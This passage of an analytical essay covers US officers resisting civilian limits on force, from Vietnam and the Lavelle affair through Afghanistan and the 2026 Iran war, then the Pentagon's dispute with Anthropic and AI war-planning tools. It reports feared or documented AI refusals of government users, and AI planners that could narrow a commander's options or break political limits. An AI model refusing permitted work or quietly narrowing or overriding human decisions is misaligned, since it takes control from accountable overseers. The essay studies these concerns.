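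This pattern explains how the same officers could be cautious about starting wars and angry about limits on how they were fought. The Never-Again Club of the 1950s held both attitudes, and so did Weinberger and Powell. But ten escalation decisions is a small sample, and decisions made within one war are not independent. Betts also had to judge which adviser was more aggressive, which is hard when one wants a short, heavy attack and another wants a long, light one.

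Christopher Gelpi and Feaver tested a similar idea with far more cases in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (2002). They compared the share of veterans among American political leaders from 1816 to 1992 with the country's military disputes. When more leaders were veterans, the United States started fewer disputes but used more force in those it started. The veterans were politicians, many of whom had served briefly, so the result supports Betts only indirectly. It suggests that the preference for decisive force predates the Vietnam War.

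### What officers told survey researchers

In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of universities in North Carolina, surveyed nearly 5,000 people. The respondents included officers the services had picked out for advancement, prominent civilians and members of the public. Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn directed the project.

One set of questions concerned decisions to use force abroad. For each part of such a decision, the researchers asked whether military leaders should be neutral, advise, advocate, or insist. Kohn, writing in the *Naval War College Review* (2002), reports that at least half of the rising active-duty officers chose "insist" on four matters:

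- setting rules of engagement;
- making sure that clear political and military goals exist;
- developing an exit strategy;
- deciding what kinds of units to send.

Feaver and Kohn wrote in *The Gap*, published in The National Interest, that this contradicted the traditional understanding of civilian control. They later edited *Soldiers and Civilians* (2001), a book of studies from the project. Kohn says that "insist" in the questionnaire meant trying to compel civilians to accept the military's view.

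Some officers may have meant less than that. Insisting on clear goals could just mean asking repeatedly until someone answers, as Taylor might usefully have done in 1965. The result on rules of engagement is harder to explain away, because leaders put many of their political restrictions in those rules. But the rules also cover self-defence, and an officer could reasonably insist that his troops be allowed to shoot back without wanting to decide which cities to bomb. A single question could not distinguish between these two demands. The survey also does not show what the officers did when a real president disagreed with them.

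According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap*, Kohn had already warned in his 1994 article "Out of Control" that civilians were losing control of policies "great and small", though he put the chance of a military takeover at "virtually nil".

Later surveys have asked more about disobedience than about political limits. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports an anonymous survey of 221 senior officers at three of the five American war colleges about how they would respond to morally objectionable orders. Most thought officers should use moral discretion when needed. Only 18.4 percent of the students responded, and they may have had stronger views than those who didn't. An order not to bomb a target also seldom requires an officer to do wrong himself, although he may feel responsible for the losses that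 follow.

A survey of West Point cadets caused concern in 2020 because a minority did not fully accept the usual norms of civilian control. In Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020), the military lawyer Eugene Fidell called one question about doubtful orders "vague" and said how cadets would act was a separate question from how they answered.

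### The forms resistance takes

Brooks and Pion-Berlin define dissent as military leaders' efforts to resist political leaders' initiatives, and sort its methods by how they work. Officers can make a policy more politically damaging to pursue by appealing to the public or to allies in Congress. They can use their position in the bureaucracy to conceal, obstruct or delay. They can use force or withhold it, and they can build opposition inside the armed forces. American officers have mostly relied on political appeals and bureaucratic resistance.

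A high estimate of the force required can stop an operation before it starts, but it is good evidence of resistance only if the officers who gave it privately believed a lower one. In 1992 a senior general told Congress that imposing a cease-fire in Bosnia might take 400,000 troops. NATO later policed a peace there with about 60,000, but that was a much easier job because the parties had already signed an agreement. Ridgway's Army also gave a discouraging estimate for Indochina in 1954, and later events gave little reason to think it was inflated.

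Officers can also leave out the options they dislike. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, asked for about 40,000 more troops and also presented a much larger option and a much smaller one that few people took seriously. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), President Barack Obama complained that his advisers had really given him only one option. Woodward also reports that Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, tried to keep the White House from seeing a plan for 20,000 troops that his own deputy had worked on. Mullen thought the plan would fail, but he should have argued against it rather than try to withhold it from the president. Officers or software drafting the options can settle much of the decision before the president chooses.

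Appeals to Congress or the press are easier to see. MacArthur's 1951 letter to Joseph Martin is the clearest case, since he had been ordered to get such statements approved first. The Stennis hearings of 1967 are less clear, because the officers were answering questions that senators had a right to ask. In October 1992, a month before the presidential election, Powell published an article in The New York Times against limited intervention in Bosnia while he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He was defending the policy of the president he served, but he was also making it harder for the next president to adopt a different one.

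Delay leaves less evidence, because an organisation can comply on paper. From 1961 Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for fighting guerrillas. In his book on the Army and Vietnam, Krepinevich describes how the Army added courses and wrote reports but changed its organisation and plans very little. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, assured Kennedy that "any good soldier can handle guerrillas". Brooks and Pion-Berlin treat Krepinevich's history as evidence that this kind of resistance can work. Decker probably believed what he said, so officers may think they are using sound judgment when a president thinks they are stalling.

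### The Lavelle affair

American commanders have rarely been accused of breaking the bombing rules. The best-known case is General John Lavelle, who lost command of the Seventh Air Force in 1972. Air Force investigators found that he had ordered 28 missions, totaling 147 sorties, that broke the rules of engagement and led to false reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to keep him on the retired list as a major general, two ranks below the one he had held.

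Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified anything. The rules let fighters attack missile and gun sites in the southern part of North Vietnam that fired at American aircraft or were "activated against" them. Pilots normally got a warning tone when an enemy radar locked on. In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their long-range radars to their missile batteries, so the batteries had to switch on their own radars for only an instant. They shot down two American aircraft this way in December. Lavelle concluded that every aircraft over the North was now being tracked for attack, and that the condition in the rules was therefore always met.

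Lavelle's superiors encouraged him. Besides Laird's advice to use the rules to the full, word came from Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at a conference in Honolulu that December that commanders should be more aggressive. They could raise the number of escorts on a reconnaissance flight from two to sixteen, and the chiefs would not question their aiming points. But after Lavelle bombed a radar site at Moc Chau on 5 January 1972, the chiefs sympathised with his reasons but told General Abrams that the attack had broken the rules and must not be repeated.

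On 23 January Lavelle ordered a strike on the airfield at Dong Hoi as a North Vietnamese fighter headed there. The crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted, and Lavelle told his staff that they could not report "no reaction". He later said he had meant that the radars had reacted. His subordinates passed the order down as an instruction to report enemy fire, and analysts kept reporting it after later raids. His headquarters also received accurate accounts, which he sent up the chain of command from early February, and these reached Nixon.

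When Nixon secretly loosened the rules on 3 February, he told his ambassador in Saigon, "Do it, but don't say it." Kissinger wanted secrecy because news of the strikes might spoil Nixon's coming visit to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010).

Clodfelter makes a strong case that Lavelle did not set out to deceive his superiors, since Lavelle sent the president accurate reports of the disputed strikes. His claim that Lavelle broke no rules is weaker. About 70 percent of the strikes came after Lavelle began sending those reports, which leaves a substantial number that Nixon's February order cannot have authorised. The rule Clodfelter quotes covers missile and gun sites, but the strikes in November and January hit runways. He also cites a message of 6 January as proof that Abrams accepted Lavelle's reading of "activated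 against", but the passage he quotes shows only that Abrams thought the linked radars were dangerous and wanted something done about them.

The affair fits Feaver's model awkwardly because Lavelle had several principals who wanted different things. Nixon wanted the strikes, the chiefs forbade one and praised another, and Congress didn't know about the change. After the sergeant's letter exposed the affair, the Air Force announced that Lavelle was retiring for "personal and health reasons". Lavelle shirked a good deal if shirking means breaking the rules that Congress and the public believed were in force, but little after 3 February if it means ignoring what the president wanted.

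The Senate committee refused to restore his rank in 2010, although Obama supported the request. Congress raised him to lieutenant general in the defence authorisation act for 2025, and Clodfelter wants his fourth star restored too.

### Where advice becomes pressure

Almost everyone in this literature agrees that officers should give frank advice in private, however unwelcome, and should refuse illegal orders. They disagree about what officers may do when they think a lawful order will fail.

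McMaster found that the chiefs did not press their objections to Johnson, and Kohn thinks many officers have misread this as a call to resist. On Kohn's reading, McMaster faults the chiefs only for failing to speak frankly to their superiors, and to Congress when asked. Kohn regards leaks and public campaigns as improper pressure, along with resigning in protest unless an officer's conscience leaves him no choice. Feaver similarly holds that civilians have "a right to be wrong". An officer may be the better judge of a military risk, but voters gave him no authority to decide whether the country should take it.

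Other writers allow officers more room to dissent. *Dissent and Strategic Leadership of the Military Professions* (2008) asks whether the armed forces are an obedient bureaucracy or a profession with real autonomy, and argues that the answer should largely determine how military leaders behave, including whether they dissent in public. It responds to the 2006 "Revolt of the Generals", in which several retired generals called for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to resign. Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, goes further, arguing in an essay reposted by Feral Jundi that an officer is obliged to disobey even a legal order when his moral duty outweighs his duty to obey.

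War on the Rocks examines a milder argument, which it finds the least troubling, that officers may change or ignore a particular task to achieve the purpose of their orders. This makes sense for a lieutenant told to cross a bridge that has collapsed, but it works badly for political restrictions because a restriction is usually part of the purpose. For example, a pilot who crossed into China to destroy a target would not serve Johnson's aims better than one who followed Johnson's instructions.

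People also tend to judge resistance by whether they like the policy being resisted. Someone who condemns MacArthur for going to Congress may admire Milley for doing so in 2020, when the aim was to prevent the use of force. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that follows when a commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force in ways that threaten civil liberties at home. Such cases involve constitutional rights as well as military judgment, which may justify treating them differently. But anyone who would allow resistance only in these cases needs a reason other than agreement with the general.

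One way to distinguish advice from pressure is by the effect on the leader's choice. Advice gives a president better information and leaves the options open, while pressure removes an option or makes it harder to choose. By that test, telling Johnson that a border strip would lead to aircraft losses was advice, even when he was told more than once. Hiding a smaller plan from a president is pressure, even if the plan is bad. The test doesn't settle whether a pessimistic estimate is advice or pressure, because an honest estimate and an inflated one can contain the same number.

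Feaver and Kohn (2021) write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that generals and admirals support the principle of civilian control but have seldom considered how it works in practice.

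## Limits on force and on military AI models, 2009–2026

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command in Afghanistan, told his troops to call in fewer air strikes. Soldiers complained about the order much as pilots had complained about the circles around Hanoi, but this time the limits came from their own commander, who thought they would help him win. By 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was also complaining about such rules. He called them stupid, though he had the power to change them, and made a similar complaint about the companies that sold software to the Pentagon.

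### McChrystal's directive

The United States and its NATO allies were fighting the Taliban, the Islamist movement they had driven from power in 2001. In May 2009 an American air strike on the village of Granai killed at least 26 civilians by the American military's count and 140 by the Afghan government's. McChrystal's *Tactical Directive* (2009) warned that troops could win tactical victories and still suffer a strategic defeat if they alienated the population. It told leaders at every level to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still ask for a strike in self-defence if they had no other way to deal with the threat.

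Unlike Johnson, McChrystal restricted bombing for military reasons, so his order was not strictly a political restriction. However, Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, had been protesting air strikes for years.

The order seems to have saved civilians. According to the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, foreign and Afghan government forces killed 596 civilians in 2009, down from 828 the year before, even though more foreign troops were arriving. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell from 552 to 359.

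Many soldiers thought McChrystal's directive was getting troops killed. Some told reporters that officers below him had added their own rules, and that the enemy had often gone by the time anyone approved a strike. They often cited an ambush at Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border, in September 2009. Officers at a nearby base turned down repeated requests for artillery, and five Americans died. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the base rather than the directive. Still, a cautious officer may well refuse more requests when his general has just told everyone to be careful.

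General David Petraeus, who had written about the Never-Again Club as a young officer, replaced McChrystal in 2010. He kept most of the directive but forbade subordinates to tighten it without his approval. This suggests he took the soldiers' complaint seriously and mostly blamed how officers had applied the rules.

The effect of the tighter guidance on American deaths is hard to measure. American deaths rose from 155 in 2008 to 499 in 2010, but troop numbers roughly tripled and many of the new troops went into Taliban strongholds. Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties for the American military, found no sign that the guidance had led to more military deaths. His finding is evidence against the soldiers' view but does not refute it, because nobody can cleanly separate the effect of one order from that of a simultaneous troop surge.

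### Whether civilian deaths raised later attacks

McChrystal's reasoning depended on the claim that killing civilians produces more insurgents. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and colleagues tested it in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), using NATO's records of civilian casualties over fifteen months from January 2009. Among districts with similar earlier trends in violence, they compared those where foreign troops had harmed civilians with those where the troops had not. A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to roughly six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

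Casualties in other districts had no such effect, so the researchers thought local revenge was a better explanation than Taliban propaganda, which would have spread more widely.

The matching is a sensible method, but it can only correct for differences that show up in past violence. If troops harmed civilians where they were about to start a large operation, attacks would have risen there anyway. The study also measured only one side of the tradeoff, since it could not count attacks by fighters who escaped because nobody bombed them.

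The same researchers did not find the effect in Iraq either. Condra and Jacob Shapiro later found it there in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), using weekly data on Iraqi districts. Attacks rose after American and allied forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did so. The different results suggest that the answer depends partly on the data and the method.

For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun areas where the Taliban were strong. People are unlikely to tell a stranger that they support the Taliban, so the interviewers asked about policies and told some respondents which side backed those policies. Harm from foreign troops reduced support for those troops and increased support for the Taliban. Harm from the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban much less, and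 did little to increase support for the foreign troops. On this evidence, foreign troops can't expect the population to judge both sides by the same standard.

In later work, Lyall examined nearly 23,000 air strikes and shows of force (low passes meant to frighten people, without bombs) in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011. Insurgent attacks increased near the strikes for at least 90 days, but civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Lyall thinks insurgents attacked to show local people that the strikes had not weakened them. If he is right, a strike that kills no civilians may still provoke attacks. That is a reason to bomb less, but also a reason to doubt McChrystal's explanation of why strikes provoke attacks.

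The study with the best design is Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), which examines bombing in Vietnam. During the war, American officials fed answers to questions about each hamlet into a computer, which calculated a security score and rounded it to a grade. The grade influenced which hamlets American aircraft bombed. Because of the rounding, two hamlets with almost identical scores could receive different grades. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just on either side of these thresholds, which is close to a natural experiment. Bombing increased communist military and political activity and weakened local government.

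That strongly supports Krepinevich's argument that firepower in the villages helped the enemy. It has almost no bearing on Admiral Sharp's argument about Haiphong, because closing a port works by stopping supplies, not by changing what villagers think. Together, these studies support limits on bombing among a population whose cooperation an army needs, but they give much less guidance for a war against another state's missiles and ships.

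### The loosening of 2017

In August 2017 President Donald Trump announced that he had lifted restrictions on American forces in Afghanistan and said that micromanagement from Washington did not win battles. His defense secretary, James Mattis, told Congress that October that he had dropped a rule that generally let aircraft strike the Taliban only near Afghan troops or their American advisers.

American aircraft released 1,337 weapons in Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019. The United Nations counted 700 civilians killed by air strikes in 2019, some of them in strikes by the Afghan air force. The political scientist Neta Crawford calculated that civilian deaths from strikes by the American-led coalition alone had more than quadrupled since 2016.

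In February 2020 the Taliban signed an agreement under which American troops would leave, and in August 2021 the group took Kabul. Supporters of the looser rules can say that bombing helped bring the Taliban to negotiate. But like the agreement of January 1973, this one let the United States withdraw without securing the ally it left behind. Afghanistan is a poor test of whether freer bombing can win a war, because Trump wanted to leave and had far fewer troops there than Obama had at the peak. It does show that lifting limits on air strikes could not make up for a weak Afghan government.

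### Hegseth and the war with Iran

Hegseth served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an officer in the Army National Guard and became defense secretary in January 2025. In *The War on Warriors* (2024) he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq telling his platoon that they could not shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher until he pointed it at them with intent to fire. Hegseth told his men to ignore this advice. In September 2025 he assembled hundreds of generals and admirals in Virginia and promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters".

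On 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, he applied the same idea to that war. Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026) quotes him promising "No stupid rules of engagement, no nation-building quagmire." He called the goals of Operation Epic Fury "laser focused".

The second half of that promise limits the aims of a war. Like Bush in 1991, Hegseth wanted to fight for limited aims without limits on the means. His position, like Weinberger's tests, also calls for clear objectives.

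Hegseth argues, as many veterans do, that complicated rules make soldiers hesitate and that the men who write them rarely face the danger. He is probably right about some rules. The lawyer's instruction, as Hegseth tells it, would have left soldiers very little time to save themselves. But rules of engagement combine several kinds of limit. Some restate the law of war, which a secretary has no power to suspend. Others protect friendly troops, or carry out a president's decision to keep another country out of the war. An officer told only that the rules are stupid doesn't know which of these he may disregard. McChrystal and Petraeus argued in Afghanistan, as critics of Hegseth's approach have since, that a rule may make a unit miss an opportunity and still help win the war.

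In the Vietnam debate, officers had complained about restrictions set by civilians, but Hegseth is a civilian who can change most of the rules himself, subject to the president and the law. He therefore could not blame politicians for restricting the military if the war went badly. If he loosens the rules, officers have to follow the looser ones as long as their orders are legal, just as Sharp had to follow Johnson's tighter ones.

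The United States and Iran had not settled their war by early December 2026. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that they reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but that the memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the channel that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that the two sides exchanged strikes again that month and then agreed to stop, and that America's Gulf allies had lost faith in its promise to protect them. In August, Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts that had paused the fighting without leading to a lasting agreement.

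By then Trump preferred economic pressure. The American navy blockaded Iranian ports and escorted tankers, while Iran demanded that ships use its own route and reported that several other ships had hit mines. Shipping through the strait was about 65 percent below its pre-war level in the week to 18 November, according to figures in Standart's *Пробив*, a Bulgarian news report. Iran was offering to reopen the strait within two days if Washington first met conditions including an end to the blockade and Iranian access to frozen assets.

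On 3 December, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the blockade had turned back or redirected 163 commercial vessels. That day, Trump wrote that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" and doing so "without even using major force". He added that he could end the war very quickly.

Nine months after Hegseth's promise, Trump was boasting about restraint. Replacing bombing with a blockade is a limit on means, and Trump chose it for his own reasons, as Johnson had chosen his limits. He may have judged that more bombing would not open the strait, or that it would not be worth it. Either judgment would show how hard it is for a government to fight without limits once an enemy has found a way to resist that firepower can't easily stop.

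The war counts against the belief that a powerful attack with few restrictions will end quickly in a settlement. It does not prove that tighter rules of engagement would have worked better. The deadlock concerns shipping, sanctions and trust, which the rules for pilots hardly affect, and the strikes may have done lasting damage to Iran's forces. It would have been useful to apply Powell's question to Hormuz and ask how the situation there might develop after force had changed it.

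In November Hegseth gave a rare press briefing to denounce impeachment charges against him, calling his potential removal an attack on his "success" (Myers, 2026, *Hegseth denounces impeachment charges in rare press briefing*).

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In it he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses. He also said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", a remark about Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

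The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic let the department use the model for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The contract terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

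In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law had not anticipated.

The department objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe products out of government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force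 it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, had a more specific worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If a commander had to call a supplier during an operation, the supplier would have a role in command. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January.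 Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and the department did not dispute that Amodei had told it Anthropic had not objected to this one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and wrote that he would never let a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

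OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force, which together were much of what Anthropic had wanted. But a contract that allows every lawful use can contain such limits only if they follow from existing law or from policies the department has accepted, and the department can change its policies. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his employees. He may have been right, but he was judging a competitor on the day his own negotiations had collapsed.

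### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the first law, along with Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a panel of the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
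|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same list, but ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
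| Skipped procedures | A serious error | A harmless error |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Lin thought that Congress had aimed the first law at covert sabotage, not at a company arguing openly over contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, read the second law more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that he held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

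The statutes don't fully explain the different rulings, because the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin relied on the government's own behaviour. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here" on a contract, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would do this, and concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. The majority in Washington found that the exclusion followed from the refused contract term and had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy. Lin was also judging much wider measures, including a ban on contractors' private business that the government admitted no statute authorised. Those measures look more like punishment than a decision about what the department's own contractors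 may use.

The most important factual question for military software is whether Claude might refuse an order at a critical moment. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority on "the deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority noted that Claude had already refused some government users and feared that Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training.

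This fear is reasonable in general, but the evidence for it was thin. The best-documented refusals described in Lin's order occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The limits on the department's own use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter or switch off a model it had delivered. The department also tests each new version before using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Testing would probably catch a refusal Anthropic announced in advance, but it might miss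 an unusual one. Commanders can't wait for a supplier to fix a problem during a battle.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought that the law targeted threats such as foreign sabotage and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a narrower purpose.

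The war with Iran had already influenced the case. In April the same three judges refused to suspend the designation while they reviewed it. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, it said the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive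 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Krumins and Ligon (2026) list the case as unresolved that month in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

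### A president's limits and a supplier's limits

Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic sounds like his complaint about rules of engagement, since in both cases someone far from the fighting restricts the people doing it. But Johnson could forbid strikes near China because voters had elected him and the Constitution made him commander in chief. Amodei was not elected, so voters could not remove him if Anthropic's limits were wrong, and he would not have to answer to Congress for a failed operation.

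The government's best argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier never means to sabotage anything. An army can't quickly replace a product it has built into its classified systems, and Hegseth himself allowed six months for the change.

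Unlike a disobedient general, a supplier has the right not to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another company's model. Lin likewise accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The two sides could therefore have parted without deciding who controls the military. The lawsuits arose because the government also tried to stop others from dealing with Anthropic.

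The company's two limits also deserve different treatment. Its claim that Claude can't reliably control lethal weapons is technical, like a manufacturer's warning that a part will fail in extreme cold. Officers may decide to take the risk, but they should want to know about it. The limit on surveillance rests on a judgment about what a democracy should allow. Anthropic may refuse to take part, as any company may, but its skill at training models gives it no special authority on that question. Congress has that authority, and if it banned AI surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply to every supplier, including those whose contracts allow "any lawful use."

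Until Congress acts, such a clause leaves the executive branch to interpret the law for itself, often in secret. This is the strongest reason for suppliers to set limits too, though those limits are an unreliable safeguard when a competitor can offer a contract without them.

People on both sides sometimes treat these questions as one. Someone can agree with Hegseth that a software company should have no say in operations and still think Hegseth should set tighter rules of engagement. "Any lawful use" removes only the supplier's restrictions. If a president forbids bombing a port that is a lawful target, officers still may not bomb it, and any software that helps them plan must exclude it too.

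## How language models behave when a war plan is subject to limits

American staff officers already use language models to draft and compare military plans. Researchers have run similar models through hundreds of simulated crises, mostly to see how much force the models recommend. They have less often tested whether a model will keep to a limit set by someone in authority.

### Planning tools in use and on trial

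Thunderforge comes closest to a general AI planner. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced it in March 2025 for the commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI builds it with Anduril and Microsoft. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the military wanted software that could take in large volumes of planning information, find patterns, and draft operations plans and orders. The software also had to simulate different courses of action (ways of carrying out the same mission) and compare their advantages.

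Staff officers then review the drafts, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The developers promised that Thunderforge's agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would always work under human oversight, according to The Maritime Executive. In spring 2025, an official at the Pacific command told Defense One (2025) that the command was already using a language model for "courses-of-action assessment". The command tried parts of Thunderforge in a tabletop exercise that June. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes a description of a design in which several agents criticise a war plan and point out weaknesses that human planners have missed.

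Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises the system's speed. *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that an unnamed research organisation tested the system and found its output at least as good as that of control groups. Both accounts promote a Scale AI booklet, and neither reports the number of teams or whether the plans kept to any limits.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is closer to the fighting. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that it draws on more than 150 data sources. Her sources said the system was using Claude in the war with Iran, although the Pentagon was by then trying to remove that model. A military spokesman told her that AI first screened incoming data so human analysts could concentrate on verification and harder analysis.

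NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes how Palantir's demonstrations divide the work:

1. The software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity.
2. The analyst asks a chatbot what unit it might be, and can send a drone for a closer look.
3. The analyst asks for courses of action. In one example, the chatbot offers an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team.
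4. A commander approves one of them.
5. The software plans routes and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

The commander decides, but from a list the chatbot has drawn up. Even if no one intends it, a list with three kinds of attack and no option to wait could narrow the commander's choice, much as Obama's advisers narrowed his in 2009.

The pace also makes review harder. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a retired admiral estimates that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, with a human still "in the loop". That is about one target every 90 seconds, though many people can review targets at once. Johnson approved targets one by one at his weekly lunches, which no president could do at that pace. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes an attempt to go even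 faster.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents suit this work because they turn a person's instructions or intent into tasks. If so, the software also has to interpret any limits that come with the instructions.

### Three kinds of failure

An AI planner could mishandle limits in three ways. It could escalate by recommending more force than a crisis calls for. It could choose targets that the law of war protects. Or it could plan a lawful attack that political leaders have forbidden. A test for one of these failures is weak evidence about the others.

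Johnson's limits were stricter than the law, so a planner in 1967 could have obeyed the law and still broken them. But obeying a president doesn't always require restraint. In 1972 Nixon complained that his commanders were not using the freedom he had given them, and a cautious planner might have failed him in the same way.

### How much force models choose

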